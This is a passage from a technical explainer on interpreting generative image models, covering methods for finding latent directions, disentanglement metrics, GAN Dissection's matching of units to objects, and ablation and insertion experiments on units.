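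There is also a theoretical reason to expect only modest gains from ICA in W space. If the principal coordinates were independent and exactly Gaussian, then after rescaling to equal variance, every rotation of them would be equally independent, and ICA could not identify a best one. The actual coordinates are close to this case, so ICA can use only small departures from it.

ICA did find additional directions in *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021). The paper looked for directions in the image vectors of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and then transferred them to StyleGAN. The additional directions included "surprised/shocked/excited" and "elder/grandma", while late principal components gave no meaningful edits. Because CLIP learned from captions, though, its directions may match words more readily than directions in W space do.

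Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, took a different approach and trained the directions. Their method picks a direction $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$ at random, and generates one image before the step and one after it. A second network, the reconstructor, sees the two images and guesses both $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the reconstructor $R$ and the matrix of directions $A$ together to minimize

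$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat{k}) + 0.25\,L_r(\varepsilon,\hat{\varepsilon})\big]$$

where $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ are the guesses, $L_{cl}$ penalizes a wrong direction and $L_r$ a wrong step size. The generator itself stays fixed. The hope is that directions will be easiest to tell apart when each changes something different.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged the directions. Each saw ten starting images per direction and accepted it only if it acted consistently and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. These are the shares of positive judgments:

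| Generator | Random directions | Plain coordinates | Learned directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| BigGAN | 19% | 66% | 69% |

Learning the directions helped a great deal on the two simplest generators, but learned directions did no better than random ones on Progressive GAN's faces and barely beat the plain coordinates on BigGAN. Directions can also be easy to tell apart without each controlling one thing. On anime faces, the reconstructor identified the direction 99% of the time, but people accepted only about a quarter of the directions. A direction that always adds a hat and removes a smile would be very easy to recognize, even though it changes two things. The study did not include GANSpace, but I would want any claim about its components tested this way, with every direction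 judged and not just the best ones.

 

PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, which may cause mixing. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) applied the reconstructor method to generators trained on 246,016 slices from chest CT scans. They found eight recurring directions, including rotation, body width and position along the spine, though the labels came from one author without medical training. When they required the directions to be perpendicular, they saw more entanglement, and in one GAN setup the reconstructor's accuracy fell from 91% to 86%. Voynov and Babenko had found the constraint helpful for anime faces and BigGAN because it gave a more varied set of directions, so its effect seems to depend on the generator.

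### Scores on images with known factors

Faces have no agreed list of attributes, which makes it hard to score a whole set of directions. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, avoided this problem by training StyleGAN2 on four datasets with between three and nine known factors of variation. They took ten directions from each method, so each generated image had ten coordinates. Then they trained an encoder network to predict these coordinates from the image, so they could compute coordinates for real images whose factors they knew.

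Their main score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $f$, let $c_1$ be the coordinate that carries the most information about it and $c_2$ the runner-up. With $F$ factors,

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \frac{I(c_1; f) - I(c_2; f)}{H(f)}$$

where $H(f)$ is the entropy of the factor. The score is 1 if a single coordinate determines each factor and no other coordinate carries any information about it.

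| Source of the directions | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| Shen and Zhou's decomposition of the weights | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| Khrulkov and colleagues' analysis of deeper layers | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Reconstructor method | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

The first three columns are averages over eight generators, with five random seeds for each. GANSpace has the highest average on Cars3D, but its lead over the weight decomposition is well within the variation between runs. On Isaac3D, all the methods used the same generator, and the weight decomposition scored more than twice as high as GANSpace. As with gray hair, the generator had better-separated directions than the ones PCA chose. But this result comes from a single generator, and the scores also depend on how well the encoder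 learned each set of coordinates. The test did not include GANSpace's layer-wise edits.

MIG also doesn't detect entanglement in which one coordinate controls several factors. Suppose a coordinate encodes size in its tens digit and color in its units digit. If no other coordinate carries information about either factor, MIG is 1, the highest possible score, even though the coordinate controls both. GANSpace's low scores mean that information about each factor is spread over several coordinates. Checking whether each coordinate depends on only one factor requires a different measure, such as the modularity score that Khrulkov and colleagues also plotted.

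### Can one direction serve every image?

All these methods except the analysis of a single image's surroundings assume that one fixed vector can make the same change everywhere.

In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this kind of analysis on StyleGAN2 and found that the best directions vary across W space.

Their method computes the Jacobian $J$ of the mapping network at a given $z$, which describes how $w$ responds to small changes in $z$. A small random change $c\,\epsilon$ in $z$ moves $w$ by about $c\,J\epsilon$, so the nearby vectors have covariance $c^2 JJ^\top$. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which $w$ varies most. In effect, the method applies GANSpace's PCA to a small neighborhood around one image.

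To see how much the local directions differ between images, Choi and colleagues took the space spanned by the top $k$ directions at each of two points and computed the angles $\theta_i$ between the two spaces. One of their distances is

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2}$$

With $k = 1$, this distance is the angle between two lines. Over 1,000 comparisons, the distance between local directions was small for points very close together and much larger for two random points, though still smaller than for completely random directions. The distance from GANSpace's components to a random image's local directions fell between the distances for nearby points and for two random points. PCA therefore finds a reasonable compromise, but the agreement between local directions across W space is limited.

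Local directions can change from place to place even if W space has the simple, bell-shaped distribution that Härkönen and colleagues found. For example, twisting a round, bell-shaped cloud by an angle that grows with distance from its center changes the local directions but keeps the cloud's overall shape.

The curvature visibly affects large edits. Choi and colleagues moved 10,000 images along the first and second directions of each method and measured image quality by FID. GANSpace did fairly well for small steps, but for large ones its FID rose sharply and the faces degraded much more than with the local directions. Choi and colleagues also replaced some of GANSpace's named edits with the most similar local direction, keeping the same layers and strength. GANSpace's glasses edit also raised the head, while the local version did not. This second comparison is based on only a few pictures.

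A set of local directions takes only about 0.05 seconds to compute, but local directions are harder to name. The third direction at one face may not match the third at another, so a name given at one face may not apply at the other. A compromise is to run PCA once per neighborhood, as the tool by Li and colleagues does. Part of their evaluation measures how accurately the local components reconstruct nearby points, but components can reconstruct points accurately and still mix several concepts.

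### Checking an edit across many images

Some edits are much more consistent than others. Härkönen and colleagues report that head rotation worked on every head they tested, while the effects of the edits for baldness, makeup, white hair and wrinkles varied from face to face. Readers can easily miss this variation in a gallery with only a few starting images.

*Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) presents a tool for checking one direction on many faces. For each face, the tool generates a series of images along the direction, scores them with attribute classifiers, and fits a straight line to each attribute's scores. The slope measures how much the attribute changes, and the quality of the fit indicates how steadily it changes. In the paper's opening example, a "youth" direction changes little besides age in one face, also changes the smile in a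 second, and removes the glasses from a third.

They then compared two directions for smiling, one learned from labels and one from Shen and Zhou's weight decomposition. The labeled direction was more consistent overall, but it added glasses to a few faces. The other direction did not add glasses, but its effect was weaker and was clearest in a group of children's faces. An average score would have hidden both the added glasses and the clearer effect on children's faces.

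The tool can only notice attributes for which it has a classifier. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Lens*, removed this limit by measuring how far each edit moves an image in the feature space of a pretrained network. For a direction $d$ and a group of latent vectors $w$, the tool computes

$$\| f(w) - f(w + \alpha d) \|$$

for each $w$, where $f$ gives the features of the generated image and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A large mean and a small standard deviation suggest a strong, consistent edit. In most of their experiments, they applied 400 directions to 400 images, again using a version of the weight decomposition and not GANSpace.

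The tool showed that a "closed eyes" direction in a model of cat faces worked on most cats but not on a group of kittens, and that in another group it also opened the mouth. Kittens in the training data usually had their eyes open, which makes this similar to GANSpace's trouble with wrinkles on children. Someone still has to look at the pictures, because the measure records only the size of each change and can miss an inconsistent edit. For example, a direction that added glasses to half the faces and beards to the other half would look consistent if both changes were equally large.

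## How does GAN Dissection match units with objects?

GAN Dissection labels a unit by comparing the area of a generated image where the unit is active with the area where a segmentation model finds an object, such as a tree. If the two areas overlap enough across many images, the unit gets the label "tree". Nobody has to adjust sliders and name the results by hand, so Bau and colleagues could label whole layers at once. The method then switches units off and on to find which ones cause the object to appear.

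### From a feature map to a label

Most of the generators in the study are Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as living rooms or churches. For a unit $u$ and a concept $c$, the procedure is:

1. Generate an image $x$ from a random latent vector and record the unit's feature map.
2. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold $t$. Call this active region $A$.
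4. Run the segmentation model on the image to get $S$, the region that shows the concept.
5. Repeat this for about 1,000 images and compute the IoU, the average overlap of the two regions divided by the average area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A \cap S|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A \cup S|}$$

6. Do the same for every concept on the list, and label the unit with the one that scores highest.

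The score pools all the images, so activity in a picture without any trees also counts against the label "tree".

Much depends on the threshold. If it is too low, the active region spreads over most of the picture, and if it is too high, only a few specks remain. Bau and colleagues choose it separately for each pair of unit and concept, on a separate set of images, by maximizing mutual information divided by joint entropy:

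$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(A; S)}{H(A, S)}$$

For a pixel picked at random, the joint entropy $H$ is the total information in whether the unit is active there and whether the pixel shows a tree. The ratio is the fraction of that information that the two have in common. It ranges from 0, when the regions are unrelated, to 1, when each region determines the other.

The segmentation model was trained on labeled photographs of scenes and can identify 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. To find units that specialize in parts, Bau and colleagues also split each object into its top, bottom, left and right halves, for a total of more than 1,700 candidates.

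### How much does a passing score mean?

Suppose a unit is active on 300 pixels of an image, a tree covers 400 pixels, and the two regions share 175. Together they cover 300 + 400 − 175 = 525 pixels, so the IoU is 175/525, or about 0.33.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a match if its IoU is above 0.05. With the same two areas, an overlap of only 34 pixels is enough, since 34/666 is 0.051. 89% of the unit's active region would then lie outside the tree, and 92% of the tree would lie outside the active region. A "tree" label near the cutoff therefore means only that the unit overlaps with trees more than with anything else on the list, not that it marks them out accurately.

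The weak match is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions of these sizes in a 256 by 256 pixel image would share about two pixels on average. The information ratio shows the difference in strength more clearly than the cutoff does. It is 0.20 for the first match and 0.016 for the second.

A low cutoff is reasonable for two reasons. First, a layer 4 feature map in these generators has only 8 by 8 cells, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels of the image. The tree in the example is smaller than one cell, and even a unit specialized for trees would trace it badly. Second, a unit with a low IoU can still be quite informative. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a scene classifier that scores just 0.09 for airplanes. Yet a threshold on its peak activation separates photographs of airplanes from photographs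 of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally.

Large regions are a different problem, because they overlap by accident. If a unit is active on a share $p$ of all pixels and an unrelated object covers a share $q$, their expected IoU is about

$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at one half, this is 0.33, the same as for the good tree match. The 2018 paper also requires pixel accuracy above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels where the unit and the segmentation model are either both on or both off. Two unrelated regions that each cover half the image match on only 50% of the pixels, so they fail this requirement.

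For small objects, the accuracy condition rules out almost no matches. In the 34-pixel match, the two regions disagree on 632 of 65,536 pixels, so the accuracy is 99%. It would still be 98.9% if the regions didn't overlap. Some accidental matches also pass both tests. Two unrelated regions that each cover 10% of the image have an expected IoU of 0.053 and an accuracy of 82%.

A copy of the dissection code on Hugging Face has another safeguard, a minimum information ratio of 0.01. This would reject the accidental match, whose ratio is zero, but not the 34-pixel one. The code also suggests what the accuracy condition is mainly for. The information ratio is just as high for a unit that is active everywhere except on trees, and requiring agreement rules such units out. (This copy requires an agreement of 0.8 instead of 0.75, and when it sets thresholds by the information ratio, it also picks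 the label by that ratio and not by IoU. Someone who reruns the method may therefore get slightly different labels from those in the paper.)

IoU performs fairly well as a measure of how closely a unit matches a concept. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures in two ways, starting each time from the correct concept for a unit. The first test deleted half of the concept's labels at random, which made it too narrow. The second added as many false labels as there were true ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. On real units, the IoU score fell in 94% of cases in the first test and in nearly all cases in the second. Plain accuracy fell in only 24% and 70%, because the score is dominated by inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. The units came from classifiers and language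 models, but the same arithmetic applies to the pixels of a generated image.

GAN Dissection picks the best of more than 1,700 labels for each unit, so some matches can occur by chance even if the measure is sound. Replacing the units with random directions in the same layer gives an estimate of how many. These directions contain the same information in a different arrangement. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) reports this comparison for AlexNet, an image classifier. With a cutoff of 0.04, the units of one layer matched 72 concepts and the random directions matched 18. The units therefore line up with human concepts much better than random directions, but almost any set of directions would match quite a few concepts. The proportion of such matches may be different in a generator.

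### What the units matched

The clearest example in the 2018 paper is a unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator, which matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables vary in color, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit probably doesn't just match a texture or a brown patch. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas.

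A unit can also miss many instances of the object it is matched with. In a kitchen generator examined in the 2020 paper, the peak activation of one window unit predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image will contain a large window, but the generator often draws large windows while the unit is inactive. Other units presumably draw those windows. "Window unit" is a reasonable name as long as it isn't taken to mean that this unit draws every window.

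The concepts matched to units depend on the scenes in the training photographs. Generators trained on kitchens have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a generator trained on conference rooms has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

Units that match objects are concentrated in the middle layers of the generator. In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, Bau and colleagues found almost none in the first layer, where two units matched the ceiling to some extent and the rest matched nothing well. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colors. This order is plausible, since a generator has to determine the layout of a scene before the details of its surfaces. In the scene classifier from the 2020 paper, however, units for objects are most common towards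 the end of the convolutional layers, close to where the network classifies the scene.

That paper found the same peak in the middle of a kitchen generator, at layer 5, where units matched 19 objects, 41 object parts, one material and six colors. Two choices in the analysis probably raised the count of parts, so the count is weak evidence that generators build scenes from parts more than from whole objects. First, the list of concepts had 1,452 parts and only 335 objects. Second, the paper replaced the adjustable threshold with a fixed one, which marks the top 1% of each unit's activations. This favors small things, because a region that covers 1% of all pixels cannot score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 20%.

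The 2018 paper also compares three versions of Progressive GAN:

- The baseline version has neither of the two additions below.
- One addition gives the discriminator statistics about how much the images in a batch vary, so that it can penalize a generator whose images are too alike. This raised the number of different objects, parts and materials that units matched by more than 40%.
- A further addition rescales the activations at each pixel to keep training stable. It raised the number of units with a match by 19%.

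Image quality improved along with the matches. Matches also became more numerous and closer as a bedroom generator was trained. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that better generators learn more of the structure of a scene. That may well be right, but part of the increase could come from the segmentation model. It was trained on photographs and works better on images that look like them, so units in a better generator would get more labels even if their roles had not changed. The comparison between generators also covered only three versions of one architecture.

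### Do people agree with the labels?

To test the labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to name all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine workers looked at the images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

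| Result | Units |
|---|---:|
| Units in the layer | 512 |
| People agreed on a word | 201 |
| Of these, the method also gave a confident label | 154 |
| The method's label was the same word | 104 |
| Most raters in a second survey accepted the method's label | 149 |

Most of the 50 labels that differed from the human word were closely related to it. The method assigned "ottoman" where people said "sofa", "curtain" where they said "window", and "painting" where they said "picture". This is a good result for an automatic method, and it suggests that the cutoff of 0.05 admits few meaningless labels among these units.

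The qualification matters because people had already found the 201 units easy to name. A lenient cutoff would do the most harm among the other 311 units, and the survey results don't show how many of these units the method labeled confidently or whether those labels were accurate.

The survey can also miss labels that are too broad. Raters who see only a unit's strongest images can tell whether the label fits those images, but not whether the unit ignores other things the label covers. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary unit that responds only to pets. The label "animal" fits every image that activates the unit, so raters who see only those images would give it a perfect score. On a set of six pictures, half of them of wild animals, the label's IoU with the unit is 0.5. The 149 accepted labels are therefore unlikely to be plainly wrong, but some could be too broad.

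The images that activate a unit most strongly can also mislead people. The five rejected labels came from units whose top 20 images showed one concept while the full sample of 1,000 showed another. For one such unit, raters saw mostly sofas in the top images and rejected the method's label, "ceiling", although the unit was active mostly on ceilings across the full sample. Bau and colleagues count this as a failure of the method, but neither label seems quite right. The unit looks entangled, and one word can't express that it responds most strongly to sofas and most often to ceilings.

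*Clustered Compositional Explanations*, a later method for labeling units, suits such cases better because it looks for a separate label for each range of activation. Its labels can also be formulas such as "sofa or chair". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially and recommends reporting several measures together.

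### When the segmentation model is the problem

GAN Dissection had no confident label for 47 of the 201 units that people could name. Some of these units match concepts that the segmentation model does not have. For example, one unit was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed images, and it counted as uninterpretable because the model has no label for those bars. Units that match very rare concepts can also go unlabeled, even when the model has those concepts. When the code on Hugging Face sets thresholds by the information ratio, it ignores any concept that covers less than a thousandth of all pixels, because the sample is too small to trust.

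The segmentation model also makes mistakes, even for concepts it covers. In the 2020 paper, its average IoU against human labels is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages include many rare classes, and the model presumably does much better on tables and sofas. Still, the table unit's score of 0.34 measures its agreement with the model's labels, which may be wrong, rather than with the actual tables. Random mistakes by the model would tend to lower a unit's score, and systematic ones could give the unit the wrong name.

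Distorted images cause the second kind of mistake. In an older bedroom generator, some units were active mainly on badly formed pictures, and the segmentation model labelled parts of those pictures "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed most of these labels with a filter based on Fréchet inception distance. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and measured the distance between these and 50,000 real photographs. They then ignored every unit with a distance of 55 or more. The right limit depends on the kind of image, so someone has to choose it for each dataset. A false "curtain" label would also be harder to notice than "sky", because bedrooms often have curtains.

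### Descriptions without a fixed list

GAN Dissection can only label units with concepts from a fixed list, even if the segmentation model is perfect. Units that respond to lighting, the upper edges of objects or one thing beside another would get the nearest noun on the list or no label. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. The best label from a list of single objects would probably be "grass", which is too broad.

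Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, therefore built a method, MILAN, that writes a short phrase for each unit. They collected the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 units, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people per unit to describe what the regions had in common. The units came from seven networks, including two BigGAN generators. The descriptions trained one model to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for a set of image regions $E$, and another to estimate $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN searches for the phrase with the highest value of

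$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

The second term penalizes descriptions that would suit many units. Suppose that "grass" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has a probability of 0.1 for these regions and 0.001 in general. With natural logarithms, "grass" scores −1.15 and "grass near animals" scores −0.92, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though people would use it less often for these regions.

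In tests on four image classifiers, MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than the labels from Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' earlier version of GAN Dissection for classifiers. On a measure of text similarity, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. The measure compares wording, though, so it favors MILAN, which was trained on the same kind of human descriptions.

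MILAN's results on generators depend on its training data. It scored 0.49 and 0.52 on new units from the two BigGANs when trained on other units of the same network, but 0.34 when trained only on classifiers. It called one BigGAN unit "similar color patterns" where a person wrote "sea life". Because it works from 15 top images, it is even more exposed to the sofa-and-ceiling problem than the raters were, and it would very likely have written "sofa". Hernandez and colleagues themselves call its descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

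MILAN is also partly limited by a fixed list, because it depends on a collection of human descriptions. *CoSy* (2024) points out that this limits its use on tasks unlike those in the collection. Newer methods for vision networks rely more on pretrained language models to word the descriptions, and the ways of checking those descriptions have also changed. In several of the studies that Oikarinen and colleagues review, researchers use a pretrained model to label whether each image contains the described concept. In others, they generate images from the description and measure whether the unit responds to them.

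This last check needs no labeled images, but it has the opposite bias to the raters' survey. If the description of the pets unit is "dog", every generated dog will activate the unit and the description will look correct. The test never generates a cat, so it cannot show that the description is too narrow.

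## Do the matched units cause the objects?

A unit can match trees without causing them, like the grass unit in the imagined church pictures. Every unit in a layer gets its values from the same latent vector, so two units can be active in the same places because they have a common cause. Suppose units A and B have the same IoU with trees, but the later layers use only A to generate them. Switching off B would then leave every tree in place.

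GAN Dissection therefore has a second phase, in which Bau and colleagues force units off and on and measure how the image changes. Generators suit this test better than classifiers do. In his 2021 thesis, Bau gives the example of a hat unit in a scene classifier. Removing it lowers accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, perhaps because the network no longer detects caps and helmets. Category scores alone can't confirm that explanation. With a generator, one can turn off the tree units and see whether the trees disappear from the picture.

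### Ablation and insertion

Let $U$ be a set of units in one layer, $P$ a set of positions on their feature maps, and $r_{U,P}$ the activations there. The layer's other activations are $r_{\text{rest}}$, and $f$ stands for the later layers, which turn all of these numbers into an image. The original, ablated and inserted images are

$$x = f(r_{U,P},\, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_a = f(0,\, r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\, r_{\text{rest}})$$

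Ablation replaces the chosen activations with zeros, and insertion replaces them with a constant $k$. Everything else in the layer keeps its value.

The constant is different for each concept and each unit. It is the unit's average activation at positions that show the concept, weighted by the share $m_p$ of each position that the concept covers:

$$k_u = \frac{\sum_p m_p\, r_{u,p}}{\sum_p m_p}$$

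If a unit has activations of 10, 6 and 0 at three positions, and doors cover all of the first, half of the second and none of the third, then $k_u$ is 13/1.5, or about 8.7.

The average causal effect of the units on a concept $c$ is the difference between the two interventions:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c$ is the segmentation model's measure of how much of the concept is present at the chosen positions, and the average runs over random images and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the concept's usual share of the image to compare rare objects with common ones. If trees usually cover 10% of the area, but cover 16% after insertion and 4% after ablation, the effect is (16 − 4)/10 = 1.2.

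This single number combines the effects of forcing the units on and forcing them off, so it helps to look at the two effects separately. For example, units that raise the share from 10% to 16% when forced on but don't change it when forced off score 0.6, and so do units that cut the share from 10% to 4% when forced off but don't change it when forced on.

### Picking 20 units out of 512

Objects usually depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues look for sets of units with a large joint effect. A layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ possible sets of 20, far too many to try. They instead give each unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly the intervention acts on it:

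$$r_u^{\text{off}} = (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u, \qquad r_u^{\text{on}} = \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u$$

With an activation of 2, a constant of 10 and a weight of 0.25, partial ablation gives 1.5 and partial insertion gives 4. Because the weights vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 at once to find

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2\big)$$

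The first term rewards a large causal effect and the second discourages large weights. Each unit's starting weight is its IoU for the concept, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. Most of a church picture could never contain a door, so the training positions are chosen so that half show the concept and the other half would show it if every unit in the layer were set to its value of $k$. The method finally keeps the 20 largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

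Units chosen this way remove more trees than the same number of units with the highest IoU. The IoU ranking depends only on where each unit is active, so it would rank A and B equally, even though ablating B has no effect. It also scores each unit separately. If the later layers draw a tree wherever at least one of two units is active, removing the tree requires ablating both. The optimization can find such pairs because it changes many units together and measures the effect on the picture. Part of its advantage, however, comes from maximizing nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures.

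### Removing objects

The IoU ranking still finds units that affect the objects. For the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units in layer 4 of a church generator that had the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 random images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

After the tree units were ablated, walls and windows appeared where trees had been. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had already computed the parts of the building that the trees would normally hide. The pictures are also consistent with the later layers filling the gap from the surrounding walls, since convolutions combine neighboring positions. In that case, the generator would have computed the hidden wall only after the ablation.

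Ablating sets of 20 units from the optimization erased most of the people, curtains and windows in 1,000 generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs became smaller and sparser and rarely disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or similar objects such as paintings replaced them, much as doors and mirrors replaced windows in Radford and colleagues' early experiment.

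Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. Chairs more or less define a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. But the experiment always ablates 20 units, and some objects have many more matching units than others. In the living-room generator, 65 units in one layer matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave at least 45 intact. Chairs in conference rooms may survive for the same reason. The two explanations are compatible, since training may well produce more units for an object that nearly every picture contains. Counting the units one must ablate before each object disappears would be more informative than fixing the number at 20.

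### Adding doors

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues turned on 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator, at one position of the feature map at a time. On a building, this could produce a door whose orientation, size, material and style suited that building. Sometimes it enlarged an existing door instead. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

The 2020 paper tries to add a door at every position of an 8 by 8 feature map in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. It selects the door units by IoU and sets each one to the threshold for its top 1% of activations. Doors were easiest to add on top of an existing window and nearly impossible to add in trees or sky. A painting program uses the same technique. The user chooses a concept such as "dome" and brushes it onto a generated picture, and the program turns on 20 dome units under the brush.

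Bau and colleagues traced what happens when an inserted door does not appear by comparing the later layers with and without the insertion. To make the layers comparable, they divided the change in each feature map by that map's average magnitude. The small change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the change was larger on buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore determine whether the inserted signal becomes a door, but Bau and colleagues leave open how these layers suppress it.

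A simple threshold could explain why activating the door units adds a door to a building but not to the sky. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, d + b - 1)$, where $d$ is the strength of the door signal and $b$ is the strength of the building signal. With $d = 0.8$, the result is 0.7 on a wall where $b = 0.9$, and 0 in the sky where $b = 0$. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' description of the generator as enforcing relationships between objects. Alternatively, door activations may occur so rarely in the sky during training that the later layers never learned to draw anything from them. Either way, "door" describes what these units do on buildings, and they don't have that effect for every starting image.

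### Repairing faulty images

Bau and colleagues looked for units that cause visible faults by viewing, for each of the 512 units in layer 4, the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most. They flagged 20 units whose pictures had obvious artifacts, which took about ten minutes, and then ablated all 20.

They measured the improvement by FID. If a pretrained network's features for the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those for the generated images have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, then

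$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the means and covariances match. Bau and colleagues also asked online workers whether the modified images looked more realistic than the originals, and collected 20,000 answers.

| Generator | FID | Preferred to the original |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 43.16 | |
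| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

These are large effects for ten minutes of work, but Bau and colleagues calculated FID on 10,000 generated images chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units. The drop in FID therefore measures how well the method repairs images that were likely to be faulty, and the improvement across the generator's ordinary output is probably much smaller. The choice of images also makes random units a weak control, because they are probably less active on these images and ablating them changes less. A stricter control would ablate 20 ordinary units that are as active on these images as the artifact units.

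An automatic version scores each unit by FID, as in the filter for false labels, and ablates the 20 units with the worst scores. Half of these units were also on the hand-picked list. Bau reports an FID of 27.6 after ablating these 20 units, and 26.1 after ablating all 30 units on the two lists.

The automatic version did less well in a later test. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 images from each of three Progressive GANs that they judged by eye to be faulty. They compared the automatic version with two methods of their own. One trains a classifier to recognize faulty images, uses a heat map to find the region that led it to label each image faulty, and ablates the units that overlap most with those regions. The other, sequential correction, selects units the same way but scales them down across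 several layers.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by classifier ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal generated images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

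Ablating units chosen by FID helped with churches and bedrooms but left faces worse than random ablation did. A high FID does not always indicate a bad unit, since the unit with the fifth-highest FID in the church generator was active on pictures that looked natural. Random ablation also did damage, unlike in Bau and colleagues' test, possibly because Tousi and colleagues usually ablated a fifth of a layer's units.

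Each type of artifact involved several units. Removing one texture error required picking out 15 units by hand, because neither automatic list of 20 included them all. Ablating more units shrank a stain in another picture but also degraded the trees and the church. After sequential correction, people relabelled only about half of the images as normal, though they saw some improvement in most. The correction sometimes removed a person's glasses or changed the angle of the face.

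### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation and insertion can put a layer into a state that no latent vector would produce. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call an intervention faithful if the generator could have produced the resulting images without it. They warn that forcing a unit to a large value may overload later units and cause artifacts. They instead generate a second image and copy the chosen units' activations from it, so the copied values at least occur together in that image.

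Copying does not remove the problem entirely, because the copied values may not fit the rest of the layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a layer's activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

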